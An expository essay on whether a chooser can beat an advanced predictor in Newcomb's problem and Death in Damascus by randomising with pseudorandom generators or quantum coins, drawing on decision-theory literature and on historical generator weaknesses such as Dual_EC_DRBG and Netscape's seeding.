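# Pseudorandom and quantum randomness against an advanced predictor

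## The claim and the problem it comes from

In some decisions, a predictor forecasts what a chooser will do and acts on that forecast before the choice is made. The chooser can sometimes gain by leaving the decision to chance, because the predictor must act first and cannot be certain what the choice will be. How well this works may depend on the source of the randomness. Computers usually get random numbers from a pseudorandom generator, a deterministic program whose output only looks random, while other devices get them from quantum measurements. The argument about this difference began with Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment from decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it believes and wants.

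### Newcomb's problem

William Newcomb, a theoretical physicist at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, devised the problem, and the Harvard philosopher Robert Nozick made it public in a 1970 paper. Four years later, Gardner gave most of his *Scientific American* column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, to Nozick, who restated the problem and reviewed the letters readers had sent about it.

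The chooser faces two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The chooser may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Beforehand, a predictor with an excellent record has made a forecast. If it expected one-boxing, it put the million in the opaque box; if it expected two-boxing, it left the box empty. The chooser knows these rules, and the predictor cannot touch the boxes once the choosing starts. (In Nozick's own version both boxes were opaque. According to *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008), the transparent box makes for easier exposition and leaves the structure alone.)

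| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Chooser takes the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Chooser takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

There is a good argument for each choice. Suppose the predictor is right with probability p, whichever way the chooser goes. One-boxing then earns p × $1,000,000 on average, and two-boxing earns $1,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000,000. The two are equal at p = 0.5005, so one-boxing earns more on average even if the predictor is only slightly better than a coin toss. The argument for two-boxing comes from comparing the payoffs within each column of the table. The million is already in the box or it isn't, and in either case taking both boxes earns $1,000 more.

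Nozick thought the correlation between choice and contents was not enough to refute the second argument. He imagined a man who may have inherited a gene that kills its carriers in their mid-thirties and also inclines them to scholarship. The man would prefer an academic career but chooses baseball because scholars are more likely to carry the gene. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild", since the man's career has no effect on who his father was.

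Of the first 148 readers who tried to resolve the paradox, 89 favoured one-boxing and 37 two-boxing. Another 17 rejected the conditions of the problem as impossible or inconsistent, or denied that such a predictor could exist. The remaining five proposed ways of cheating. Other correspondents planned to settle on one-boxing while the predictor was watching and hoped to change their minds at the last minute. Nozick replied that they underestimated the predictor, presumably because a good enough predictor would also foresee the change of mind.

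### The claim in "Cheating Omega"

A chooser can also outwit the predictor by letting a random device decide, since there is then no hidden intention to detect. "Cheating Omega", a post on the rationality forum LessWrong, develops this idea. Omega is the forum's usual name for the predictor. The archive of GreaterWrong, an alternative front end to the forum, lists the post under the name gilch with the date 13 April 2017.

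The post tries to improve on one-boxing. The chooser resolves in advance to toss a quantum coin twice after Omega has set up the boxes, and to take both boxes if both tosses land tails and only the opaque box otherwise. The probability of one-boxing is therefore three quarters. Before the tosses, Omega must decide whether to fill the opaque box, and its best guess is that the chooser will one-box. So it fills the box, and the chooser gets the million every time plus an occasional extra $1,000, worth $250 on average. The post's version of the problem omits Nozick's rule against choosers who randomise. Gilch adds that the odds can be closer to even, as long as one-boxing remains more likely.

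Gilch allows that sources of randomness other than quantum mechanics might work if nobody could predict them. But "a simple computer algorithm isn't good enough against a sufficiently advanced predictor", Gilch argues, because pseudorandom sequences can be "reproduced and predicted". Gilch concludes that the chooser needs actual hardware.

A "sufficiently advanced" predictor could mean one with enormous computing power, detailed knowledge of the chooser's machine, or both. Reproducing a sequence is also different from predicting it. The difference is easiest to see with a generator small enough to work through on paper.

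### A generator worked by hand

Let x be a whole number from 0 to 15. The next number is 5x + 3 modulo 16, which is the remainder after dividing 5x + 3 by 16. Each new number gives a random-looking bit, which is 1 if the number is 8 or more and 0 if it is less.

Starting from 7, the first step gives 5 × 7 + 3 = 38, which leaves a remainder of 6, so the first bit is 0. The next step gives 5 × 6 + 3 = 33, which leaves a remainder of 1, so the second bit is also 0. The table shows six steps of this, a repeat of the run from the same starting number, and then a run from a different one.

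| Step | First run from 7 | Second run from 7 | Run from 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6, bit 0 | 6, bit 0 | 13, bit 1 |
| 2 | 1, bit 0 | 1, bit 0 | 4, bit 0 |
| 3 | 8, bit 1 | 8, bit 1 | 7, bit 0 |
| 4 | 11, bit 1 | 11, bit 1 | 6, bit 0 |
| 5 | 10, bit 1 | 10, bit 1 | 1, bit 0 |
| 6 | 5, bit 0 | 5, bit 0 | 8, bit 1 |

The starting number is the seed. The same program with the same seed produces the same bits on any machine at any time. The number the generator holds in memory between outputs is its internal state, and it determines everything that follows. Someone who reads an 8 from memory after step 3 can work out 11, 10, 5 and the rest without learning that the seed was 7.

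Goldreich's survey *Pseudorandomness* (2000) sets three conditions for a pseudorandom generator: it must be an efficient deterministic program, it must stretch its seed into a longer output, and no efficient procedure may be able to tell that output, for a randomly selected seed, from a truly random sequence of the same length. The paper-and-pencil generator fails the last condition because it runs through all sixteen numbers and then starts again. Programmers use the term more loosely, for generators that look random enough for the job at hand. The paper-and-pencil generator does resemble one of the serious constructions Goldreich describes, in which a function repeatedly updates a hidden number and the program outputs one bit of information about it at each step. But that construction needs a function that is far harder to reverse than 5x + 3.

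### True random bits and quantum coins

A true random bit is 0 or 1 with equal chance, whatever the predictor knows beforehand. An ordinary coin may not meet that last condition. Goldreich illustrates this with a game in which Alice tosses a coin and Bob has to call it. If Bob calls before the toss, he is right half the time. He does no better if he calls while the coin is spinning, even though its motion already determines the result, because he can't measure that motion accurately. Good instruments don't help him either if he has no time to process their readings. But if he also has a computer powerful enough to solve the equations of motion from those readings before the coin lands, he may do much better. Only Bob's information and computing power differ between these cases, and Goldreich concludes that randomness is relative to them.

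A quantum coin is a quantum measurement with two possible outcomes, used to make a choice. For instance, a single photon that meets a half-silvered mirror is detected either behind it or in front of it. Quantum theory assigns a probability to each outcome, and on the usual reading no earlier fact determines which one occurs. Gilch prefers the many-worlds reading, on which both outcomes occur in separate branches of the universe, so even a predictor with complete knowledge of the future would have no single result to foresee. A fair quantum coin can also produce uneven odds. Requiring two tails in a row, for example, gives odds of three to one.

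### Reproducing, predicting and distinguishing

A predictor can reproduce a generator's output by running the same program from the same seed or internal state. This takes information but hardly any intelligence. A predictor that knows the rule 5x + 3 and has seen the 7 only has to do the same arithmetic as the chooser's machine, and it can finish before the chooser begins.

Predicting from outputs means guessing the next bit better than chance after seeing only the earlier bits. Suppose the predictor knows the rule but not the seed, and sees the bits from the first run one at a time. Before the first bit, sixteen seeds are possible. The first 0 leaves eight of them and the second 0 leaves five. The 1 that follows leaves two, and the next 1 leaves only the seed 7. From there the predictor can compute every later bit. Because it couldn't see the seed, the predictor had to search for it, and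 a longer seed means the search takes more computation. The predictor also needed some earlier bits, which a chooser who plays only once may never supply.

Distinguishing means telling, better than chance, whether a sequence is pseudorandom or truly random. Goldreich measures it by running a test on both kinds of sequence and taking the difference between the probabilities that the test outputs "yes". An easy test for the small generator, which requires neither its program nor its seed, is to check whether the second half of a 32-bit sequence repeats the first. The generator's output always passes, and a truly random sequence passes with probability 1 in 65,536, so the difference is nearly 1.

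A distinguisher can examine a finished sequence, but Newcomb's predictor must forecast one particular bit before it appears. Success at the first task is therefore not enough for the predictor to fill the right box. The two tasks are still related. Goldreich cites Andrew Yao's observation that, for efficient observers, a sequence is pseudorandom exactly when its next bit is unpredictable.

### Reading the outcome and knowing only the odds

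A predictor can also know a great deal about a randomising chooser without knowing what the chooser will do. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) models this as a game in which Bob sends a robot to play on his behalf and Alice can pay to analyse the robot before she moves. In one version, called pure-strategy simulation, she learns which action the robot will take. In the other, called mixed-strategy simulation, she learns only the probability of each action.

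If a robot plays rock, paper and scissors with probability one third each, knowing those odds doesn't help Alice, but knowing each move in advance lets her win every game. In general, someone who knows only the odds must choose the single action that does best on average against all the robot's possible moves. Someone who knows the move in advance can choose the best reply to it, so their expected result is the average over those best replies.

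For the two tosses in "Cheating Omega", a predictor that knows only the odds fills the box and is right three times in four. A predictor that reads the outcome leaves the box empty when two tails are coming and fills it otherwise, so it is never wrong. In the post, gilch claims that an advanced predictor can read the outcome of a pseudorandom generator but can know only the odds for a quantum coin. Some readers objected that a predictor that can't foresee dice isn't Omega, because they took reading the outcome to be part of Omega's definition, whereas gilch took it to be something a physical predictor might fail to do.

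Kovařík and his co-authors also give a case where the gap matters outside games of pure conflict. Alice can lend Bob $100,000. Bob's robot then either shares the profit, leaving each of them $20,000 better off, or steals the loan. If Alice knows only that the robot cooperates with probability p, lending earns her an average of 20p − 100(1 − p) thousand dollars, which is positive when p exceeds 5/6. Bob therefore has a reason to lower p almost to 5/6, much as gilch's chooser lowers the chance of one-boxing towards one half. But Alice's average gain then no longer covers the $2,000 she pays for the analysis, so she stops paying for it. The only equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither gains by departing alone) is for her to refuse to lend. If she can instead predict the outcome, there is an equilibrium in which both do better.

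The timing of the random draw matters too. Suppose Bob picks at random among three robots that always play rock, paper and scissors respectively. Each move still has a one-third chance overall. But Alice can now predict the exact move with either kind of analysis, because the draw took place before she looked and the robot in front of her has no randomness left. Likewise, a pseudorandom generator with its seed already in memory has no randomness left, however random the process that supplied the seed.

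## What randomising gains, and what a readable generator costs

In Newcomb's problem with Nozick's amounts, a chooser who randomises gains a few hundred dollars if the predictor knows only the odds, but can lose hundreds of thousands if the predictor reads the outcome. The gain or loss depends on the odds the chooser sets and on how likely the predictor is to read the outcome.

### The two-toss plan against two predictors

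Let q be the probability that the random device selects both boxes, and suppose it is below one half. A predictor that knows only the odds expects one-boxing, so it fills the opaque box. The chooser then gets $1,000,000 with probability 1 − q and $1,001,000 with probability q, which comes to an average of

$1,000,000 + $1,000q.

For the two tosses, q is 1/4 and the average is $1,000,250. The chooser can bring the average close to $1,000,500 by raising q, but can't reach it, because at q = 1/2 the predictor no longer has a reason to expect one-boxing. If q is slightly above 1/2, the predictor expects two-boxing and leaves the box empty, and the average falls to little more than $500. Raising q from 0.25 to 0.499 earns another $249 but leaves almost no margin for error in the device's odds.

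Random mistakes by the predictor don't affect the gain from randomising. If the predictor knows only the odds and is wrong about whether to fill the box 1% of the time, plain one-boxing earns $990,000 on average and the two-toss plan earns $990,250.

A predictor that reads the outcome fills the box only when the device is going to select the opaque box alone. The chooser gets $1,000,000 on those occasions and $1,000 on the others, an average of

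$1,000,000 − $999,000q.

At q = 1/4 this is $750,250. The plan that gained $250 against one predictor loses $249,750 against the other.

### The break-even point

The chooser may not know which kind of predictor it faces. Suppose the predictor reads the outcome with probability r, whatever that outcome is, and otherwise knows only the odds. When the device selects the opaque box alone, the chooser gets $1,000,000 either way, just as a plain one-boxer would. A reading makes a difference only when the device selects both boxes. The chooser then gains $1,000 for certain and loses the million with probability r. Randomising therefore beats plain one-boxing only if r × $1,000,000 is less than $1,000, which means r must be below one in a thousand. The full formula for the average is

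$1,000,000 + q × ($1,000 − r × $1,000,000).

The bracket doesn't contain q. A larger q makes the gain or the loss bigger but can't turn one into the other.

| Chance r that the predictor reads the outcome | Average at q = 0.25 | Average at q = 0.49 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000,250 | $1,000,490 |
| 0.0005 | $1,000,125 | $1,000,245 |
| 0.001 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | $997,750 | $995,590 |
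| 0.1 | $975,250 | $951,490 |
| 1 | $750,250 | $510,490 |

The threshold is the smaller prize divided by the larger one, so it changes with the stakes. *On Dicing with Death* (Lu, 2018) puts only $100 in the transparent box, so r would have to be below one in ten thousand.

So far r has been the chance of a complete reading, which suits a pseudorandom generator because the predictor either has the seed or doesn't. A predictor might instead have a weak hint about the outcome, correct with the same probability whichever way the device comes out. At q = 1/4, a hint that is right 70% of the time makes no difference, because one-boxing remains more likely even when the hint points to two-boxing, and the predictor still fills the box. The hint changes the predictor's best guess only if it is right more than 75% of the time. At q = 0.499, it needs to be right only more than 50.1% of the time. A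 chooser worried about weak hints can therefore protect itself by keeping q low, which costs a few hundred dollars. Keeping q low doesn't change the threshold for a predictor that may have the seed.

A chooser who uses a pseudorandom generator in Newcomb's problem thus needs to be more than 99.9% sure that the predictor can't reproduce the generator's output, for a gain of less than $500. The same standard applies to a quantum coin, and a chooser with any serious doubt about the device should take only the opaque box.

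### Death in Damascus and the coin for sale

Newcomb's chooser can safely fall back on one-boxing, but there is no safe option in *Death in Damascus*, a story from Gibbard and Harper's *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978). A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then tells him, "I am coming for you tomorrow." The man flees to Aleppo overnight and finds Death at his door. Death explains that he was surprised to see the man in Damascus because he knew their appointment was in Aleppo.

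Death works from an appointment book that names a city and a time, and a person dies only if they are in the named city at that time. Suppose a man knows this, and also knows that Death wrote his entry long ago, based on a very accurate forecast. Death can't change the entry. But whichever city the man chooses, his choice is a sign that Death wrote down that city.

In "Dicing with Death" (2014), the philosopher Arif Ahmed added a merchant who sells a fair coin toss for a small fee, d. The man goes to Aleppo on heads and stays in Damascus on tails. Death can foresee whether he will buy the toss but not how the coin will land. Ahmed values survival at 10 and death at 0, figures that Lu reproduces. If Death is almost always right about deliberate choices, choosing either city himself is worth about 0 to the man. Buying the toss is worth 5 − d, because the coin gives him an even chance of survival.

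A coin can be worth buying even if Death can sometimes read it. If Death can read it with probability r, the man survives with probability (1 − r)/2, and by the same kind of arithmetic as before, buying the coin is worth 5(1 − r) − d, where d is the fee. With a fee of 0.1, he should buy unless the chance of a reading is 98% or more. With a fee of 1, the limit is 80%. It would therefore be reasonable for him to buy a pseudorandom generator whose seed Death may well have seen, whereas in Newcomb's problem even a 0.2% chance of a reading is too much. The limits differ because Newcomb's chooser risks a nearly certain million by randomising, while the man in Damascus risks only the fee.

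### Why causal decision theory ranks the coin below a city

These valuations treat the man's choice as evidence of where Death is, and philosophers disagree about whether he should reason like that. Evidential decision theory supports this reasoning. It weights each outcome by P(s | a), the probability of a state of the world s given that the chooser performs act a. Causal decision theory counts only what the act causes, so when the act doesn't influence the state, the theory uses P(s), the chooser's probability for s regardless of the act. Lu illustrates the difference with umbrellas. Rain is more likely on days when people carry them, but carrying one doesn't make it rain.

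In Newcomb's problem, the evidential theory recommends one-boxing and the causal theory recommends two-boxing. They also disagree about the two-toss plan. An evidential chooser likes the plan because a resolve to one-box three times in four is a sign that the opaque box is full. A causal chooser prefers to take both boxes, because whatever the opaque box holds, taking both earns $1,000 more than taking it alone, while tossing earns only $250 more on average.

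If the chooser can commit itself before the prediction, however, causal decision theory recommends committing to one-boxing, and even paying to do so, because the commitment affects what goes into the box (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021, *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*). By the same reasoning, committing to the two tosses would be worth another $250 if the predictor could learn only the odds.

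Ahmed offers his story as a counterexample to causal decision theory. Lu sets out the argument as three premises:

1. Causal decision theory does not recommend buying the coin toss.
2. Buying it is the only rational thing to do.
3. A theory that fails to recommend the only rational act cannot be correct.

The first premise has a short proof. The table lists the value of each act for each combination of Death's location and the coin's result.

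| Where Death is, and how the coin lands | Ride to Aleppo | Stay in Damascus | Buy the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleppo, heads | 0 | 10 | −d |
| Aleppo, tails | 0 | 10 | 10 − d |
| Damascus, heads | 10 | 0 | 10 − d |
| Damascus, tails | 10 | 0 | −d |

Let x be the man's probability that Death is in Aleppo. Staying in Damascus is worth 10x, and riding to Aleppo is worth 10(1 − x). Since the coin is fair and independent of Death's location, the toss is worth 5 − d whatever x is. The values of the two cities add up to 10, so at least one is worth 5 or more, which is better than the toss however small the fee d is.

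Soares and Levinstein's *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2017) gets the same result with different amounts. They value life at $1,000 and charge $1 for the coin, so on the causal theory the coin is worth $499 and one of the cities is always worth at least $500. They support the second premise by pointing out that the coin raises the man's chance of survival from zero to one half. They find it hard to believe that even committed causal theorists would turn the coin down.

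### The undecided mind

The proof shows that causal decision theory doesn't recommend the coin, but leaves open which city it does recommend. Neither city is a stable choice. In a variation on the original story, Soares and Levinstein charge $1 for the trip to Aleppo. A man who is 90% sure he will stay thinks Death is probably in Damascus, so he values staying at $100 and fleeing at $899. This makes him more inclined to flee, but as he grows surer that he will flee, he thinks Death is more likely to be in Aleppo. If he keeps revising his beliefs gradually, he ends up 50.05% confident that he will stay, where he values the two options equally.

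Something still has to break the tie, and Soares and Levinstein assume it works like a mental coin with those odds. They call this coin "pseudo-random" because the man can't detect a pattern in it but Death knows how it will land. The man dies every time, and a little under half the time he has also paid for the trip. A program that breaks ties with a pseudorandom generator fits this description well if Death knows the seed.

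The man can lose money as well as his life by wrongly trusting his mental coin to be unpredictable. Arbital's *Death in Damascus*, an encyclopedia entry on the problem, adds a $1 ticket that pays $11 if he survives. At the point of indecision he thinks his chance of survival is one half, so he values the ticket at $5.50 and buys it. The ticket never pays, because Death can foresee how the tie will break.

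Whether indecision is a good recommendation depends on whether Death can foresee the tie-break. Schwarz, in a blog post also titled *Dicing with death*, separates this from whether Death can foresee the merchant's coin, so there are four cases. The table gives the average result for a causal chooser who remains undecided between the cities and for an evidential chooser.

| What Death can foresee | Causal chooser | Evidential chooser |
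|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor the tie-break | 5 | 5 − d, by buying the toss |
| The coin only | 5 | 0, by choosing a city |
| The tie-break only | 0 | 5 − d, by buying the toss |
| Both | 0 | 0, whatever the choice |

The evidential chooser does better than the causal chooser in only one of the four cases, the one in Ahmed's story, where Death can foresee the tie-break but not the coin. When Death can foresee neither, the evidential chooser pays for randomness that the causal chooser gets for free. When Death can foresee only the coin, the evidential chooser does even worse.

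It is also a natural case for a computer program. A program has a readable tie-break if it breaks ties with a generator whose seed Death knows. If the merchant sells the program a coin toss that Death can't read, the program is in Ahmed's situation. But the program wastes the fee if it buys the output of another generator whose seed Death also knows.

Schwarz doubts that causal decision theory recommends indecision in Ahmed's case. In the philosopher Brian Skyrms's model of deliberation, a chooser compares the value of each option with the value of being undecided. Being undecided is normally worth the average of the options being considered, but here the man knows that Death will foresee how his indecision ends. Remaining undecided is therefore worth 0 to him, and going to either city looks better. But he can't settle on a city, for the reason already given, and he can't settle on the coin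 either. If he were certain of buying the coin, he would think Death equally likely to be in either city, so he could go straight to Aleppo with the same chance of avoiding Death and save the fee.

No state is stable, and Schwarz suggests that decision theory might have nothing to recommend. Another possibility is to add a rule for choosing among unstable states. If the rule ranks each state by how good it looks to someone in it, the decision to randomise ranks highest, and a causal theorist would then agree with Ahmed's recommendation. Solomon later defends causal decision theory by appealing to risk aversion in *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, but still calls the right response to this kind of instability an open problem.

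Schwarz also questions the second premise with a case in which the man loses his arms if he randomises. Evidential decision theory still recommends randomising, provided he values his arms at less than half his life. But if he is confident that he will randomise, he can reason that Death has no idea where to wait, so riding straight to Aleppo would give him the same chance of survival and let him keep his arms. This is a mistake, because Death foresees deliberate choices, including a late decision to skip the coin. Nozick's correspondents made the same mistake when they planned to change their minds at the last minute. Schwarz accepts that going straight to a city would be even worse, but argues that this doesn't make randomising rational, since it may be that none of the options is.

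### Lu's demand for an explanation

Lu accepts Ahmed's proof but doubts that the story makes sense. If causal deliberation ends in an even split between the cities, the man can act on that split himself without paying for a toss. He could also flip his own penny. The merchant's coin is worth paying for only if Death can foresee the man's tie-break and his penny but not the merchant's coin. Lu asks how that could be, because a person can't face a decision problem he can't coherently believe he is in.

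Death might predict the man's choice by fitting a statistical model to his past behaviour, as an analyst does with market data. Lu replies that meeting Death is a singular event, unlike anything in the man's past. Even someone who had gone to Aleppo every Monday of his life might do something different on the Monday after meeting Death.

The coin is worth buying even against a mediocre Death, which weakens this reply. If Death is right about deliberate choices with probability a, going straight to a city has an evidential expected value of 10(1 − a). An unreadable coin is then better once a exceeds 0.5 + d/10, which is 51% for a fee of 0.1. People are rarely random enough to keep a predictor below that accuracy. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock, paper and scissors program that, by October 2020, had reportedly won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds. The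 program could learn from a player's earlier moves, which Death could not do, but such programs also use data from other players, and Death could likewise learn from the many other people he has met.

The other method of prediction Lu considers is simulation. Death has unlimited computing power and full access to the man's beliefs and desires, and he runs through the same deliberation to make his forecast. Lu argues that Death can predict the deliberation only up to the even split. What the man does next seems random even to him, so Lu concludes that a perfect simulation of his deliberation couldn't predict it.

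That conclusion doesn't follow if the tie-break is deterministic. A pseudorandom generator's output also seems random, except to a predictor that has the seed. Death would have to simulate the tie-breaking mechanism along with the deliberation, but nothing in the story prevents this. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that a seller can perfectly predict any deterministic program whose source code they know. They think this extends in principle to any physical agent that chooses deterministically, since a predictor could copy it atom by atom. Lu's objection therefore holds only if the tie-break is truly random or Death can't access the information that determines it. Otherwise, there is a coherent version of Ahmed's story in which the man's own tie-break is pseudorandom and the merchant's coin is not.

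Soares and Levinstein picture Death as running a copy or near copy of the man's decision procedure. A copy would repeat the original's deterministic steps but couldn't reproduce the result of an indeterministic coin toss. They base their functional decision theory on this picture. On this theory, a chooser should ask what would follow if its decision procedure gave a particular output everywhere that procedure runs, including in the predictor's copy, and the man should therefore buy the coin. Soares and Levinstein acknowledge that the theory is incomplete, because it requires an account of what would be true if a mathematical function had a different output from its actual one.

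Lu has another argument that applies even if Death's power can be explained. A footballer takes a penalty against a goalkeeper who saves 99% of them by watching the kicker's muscles and face. The footballer has a gadget that randomises the direction of the kick at the last instant but leaves a small scar. Lu thinks the footballer should clearly use it, and causal decision theory also recommends it, because the goalkeeper's observations no longer help him. In a second case, the goalkeeper picks a side as soon as the footballer steps onto the pitch and then closes his eyes. Lu says that the gadget now gives the footballer no benefit and still leaves a scar, and that people want to buy Ahmed's coin because they confuse the second case with the first.

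But the second situation brings back the original disagreement. If the goalkeeper saves 99% of deliberate kicks with his eyes closed, then footballers who use the gadget score about half the time and the others hardly ever do. Someone who thinks the man in Damascus should buy the coin will also think the footballer should use the gadget. Lu concedes that causal decision theorists will fare badly in Ahmed's story if it is a genuine decision problem and the man can't randomise for himself. Lu blames this on the situation, as defenders of two-boxing do when one-boxers leave with more money.

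### Boxes for sale

Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a version in which the chooser can avoid any loss by buying nothing. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer would not take. Her predictions are right 75% of the time, so a box the buyer takes holds the money only 25% of the time. That box is worth 75 cents on average, so the buyer loses an average of 25 cents by buying it.

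A causal buyer still buys a box. At least one box must contain money, because the seller can't have predicted that the buyer would take both. The buyer's probabilities that each box contains money therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is one half or more. By causal reasoning, that box is worth at least $1.50, and it costs $1.

If the buyer picks between the boxes with a coin the seller can't predict, the chosen box contains the money half the time, and the buyer makes 50 cents on average. If the seller can read the coin with probability r and otherwise has to guess, the average profit is $1.50(1 − r) − $1, which is positive as long as r is below one third.

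But a causal buyer who has such a coin won't necessarily use it. As Oesterheld and Conitzer observe, a buyer following causal decision theory never strictly prefers the coin to both boxes. The buyer may randomise only when indifferent between the boxes, and an indifferent buyer may just as well choose in alphabetical order, which the seller can predict. An extra cent in one box may be enough to remove the indifference.

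Some causal theorists also require a choice to be "ratifiable", meaning that it must still look best to someone who knows they are going to make it. Buying a particular box fails this test, because the buyer would expect the money to be in the other one. Declining fails too, because both boxes would probably be full. If the buyer has an unpredictable coin, taking each box with probability one half is the only choice that passes. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that a decision theory should also work for choosers who are somewhat predictable. They add that a seller who foresees randomising could leave both boxes empty without knowing how the coin will land.

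The seller can also profit from a very small leak if she adjusts the prize. Suppose she reads the buyer's coin 2% of the time and guesses otherwise, so she is right 51% of the time. She then puts $2.02 in the box she expects the buyer to leave. A causal buyer still thinks one of the boxes is worth at least $1.01 and pays $1 for it. The box the buyer chooses holds just under 99 cents on average, so the seller makes about a cent on each sale.

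## What it takes to reproduce a deterministic choice

In Newcomb's problem, a 0.1% chance that the predictor reads the device is enough to cancel the gain from randomising. A predictor can read a pseudorandom generator if it can run the chooser's program before the chooser does. The argument that a predictor can foresee any deterministic choice in this way has three premises:

1. The predictor has the program that settles the choice.
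2. The predictor has the seed or internal state, and any other data the program will use.
3. The predictor can finish the computation before it must commit itself.

If all three premises are true, the predictor can compute the choice in advance. A chooser who wants to stay unpredictable has to make at least one of them false.

The program here is everything that affects the choice, including how often and in what order the chooser calls the generator. In OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, asking the generator for 20 random bytes and then for 10 produces different output from asking for 10 and then 20 (Yilek, Rescorla and colleagues, 2009, *When Private Keys are Public*).

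### Hiding the program

A chooser might write a private generator and tell nobody how it works. In the 1990s, Netscape similarly refused to release details of how its web browser generated random numbers. In *Randomness and the Netscape Browser*, Goldberg and Wagner describe how they worked out the details from the program file that Netscape distributed to its users. They argue that encryption is secure only if someone who knows every detail of the algorithm still has to try every possible key.

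Keeping the rule secret works like adding a few bits to the seed. Suppose the chooser with the small generator hides the 5 and the 3 in 5x + 3 as well as the starting number. Each can be anything from 0 to 15, so there are 256 possible rules, and the predictor's search becomes 256 times longer, as it would with eight more bits of seed. The chooser can replace a seed after a leak, but the rule is the same in every copy of the program. If the predictor can scan the chooser's machine, it gets the rule along with everything else.

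Publishing the program doesn't make it safe either, because the designer may know something about it that other readers can't work out. The best-known case is Dual_EC_DRBG, a generator that the US standards institute NIST adopted in 2006. It does arithmetic with points on an elliptic curve. Adding s copies of a point P together gives another point, sP. This is easy to compute even if s is very large, but nobody knows a feasible way to recover s from P and sP.

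The standard fixes two points, P and Q. If the internal state is s, the generator outputs the horizontal coordinate of sQ, minus its top 16 bits, and takes the horizontal coordinate of sP as its next state. Now suppose someone knows a number d for which P = dQ. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, explain how that person can get from one output to the next state:

1. Guess the missing 16 bits, which takes at most 65,536 attempts, and use the equation of the curve to recover the point sQ.
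2. Multiply this point by d. The result is d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP.
3. Take the horizontal coordinate of sP. This is the next state, and it determines all later output.

The same trick works with small numbers if powers replace multiples. A generator in state s could output 5 to the power s and move to state 10 to the power s, keeping only the remainders after dividing by 23. If the state is 7, the output is 17 and the next state is 14. The designer chose 10 because it is the remainder of 5³, which is 125. Anyone who knows about the 3 can find the next state by cubing the output, since 17³ is 4,913, which leaves a remainder of 14. They can then compute the next output, 13. Anyone could find the 3 by trial and error with numbers this small, but with 256-bit numbers, only someone who chose the points to have this relationship is likely to know it.

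Microsoft researchers Shumow and Ferguson made the attack public in August 2007 in *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*. They tested it by replacing Q with a point of their own, and 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the internal state every time. They did not accuse anyone of planting a back door, because they did not know where Q had come from.

In a 2004 email, later reproduced by Bernstein and colleagues, Don Johnson, who had presented the generator at a NIST workshop, told a NIST cryptographer that Q was in essence the public key for "some random private key", which is the secret that opens the back door. Johnson added that the US National Security Agency had rejected a different way of generating Q, which would have made the secret much harder to obtain. In 2013 the *New York Times* reported that classified memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered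 the weakness.

The real d is not public, so Bernstein and colleagues tested the attack on encrypted web connections by putting their own points into existing software. On a 16-processor cluster, recovering the state took less than three seconds for one library, about an hour for another, and a little over three hours for the hardest Microsoft case.

Even someone who knows d needs to see some output first, so they have nothing to predict from if a chooser settles a single choice with the generator's first output. Fresh input also slows the attack. OpenSSL mixed the time, a counter and a process number into each request for random bytes. The attack took 0.02 minutes if the attacker knew all of these, and up to 83 minutes if the attacker didn't know the microsecond. Each further unknown bit doubled the maximum time, so twenty more would have raised it to 166 years on the same cluster.

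### When the chooser draws the seed

Suppose a predictor makes a complete scan of the chooser's machine at nine o'clock and fills the box or leaves it empty at ten, and the chooser decides at eleven. If the seed was in memory at nine, the scan includes it, even if the seed came from a quantum measurement.

If the chooser draws the seed from hardware at half past ten, it isn't in the scan, so the predictor would have to foresee what the hardware will produce. Whether it could is a question about physics, discussed in "Whether any predictor could foresee a quantum coin". A seed drawn at half past nine is safe only if the predictor doesn't look again before ten. The chooser has to draw the seed after the predictor's last chance to learn something and act on it.

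"Cheating Omega" contrasts a computer algorithm with actual hardware, but most computers use both. Bernstein and colleagues write that a computer normally collects a little physical randomness, removes any bias, and uses a pseudorandom generator to stretch the result into many numbers. If the generator is seeded this way after the prediction is made, its output can be as hard to predict as the hardware's, at least for a single choice by a chooser whose output nobody has seen.

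But in that situation the chooser doesn't need the generator. One true random bit, drawn after the prediction, is enough to choose once between two actions at even odds, and two bits are enough for the two-toss plan. Someone who can draw a 256-bit seed at half past ten can just use its first two bits. Stretching a seed is useful when the chooser needs more random bits than the hardware can supply, which is rare for someone who plays once.

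A generator can still protect against bad hardware. The chooser takes one bit from the generator and one from the hardware, and uses 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. If the hardware bit is truly random, so is the result, even if the predictor knows the generator's bit. If the predictor can read the hardware bit, it still needs the generator's seed to work out the result.

### Why searching for the seed may not help

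A predictor that lacks the seed could try every possibility, but without any earlier output it can't rule out the wrong ones.

Suppose the chooser runs 5x + 3 from a seed drawn after the prediction, and takes both boxes if the first two bits are both 1. The predictor can run the program from all sixteen seeds. Five of them (1, 5, 8, 12 and 15) select both boxes, and the other eleven select the opaque box alone. The predictor therefore knows only that the chance of two-boxing is 5/16, and it fills the opaque box on those odds.

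More computing power wouldn't help the predictor, because it has already computed everything there is to compute, but partial information about the seed might. If the predictor learned that the seed would be 12 or more, two of the four remaining seeds would select both boxes, so it would no longer have a reason to expect one-boxing.

### Seeds that were easy to guess

Real attackers usually have something to check their guesses against. Netscape's browser calculated its seed from the time of day, its own process number (a label the operating system gives each running program) and that of the program that had started it. An attacker with an account on the same machine could look up both process numbers and use network monitoring software to determine the time to within a second. The attacker then had to guess only the microsecond, which had a million possible values.

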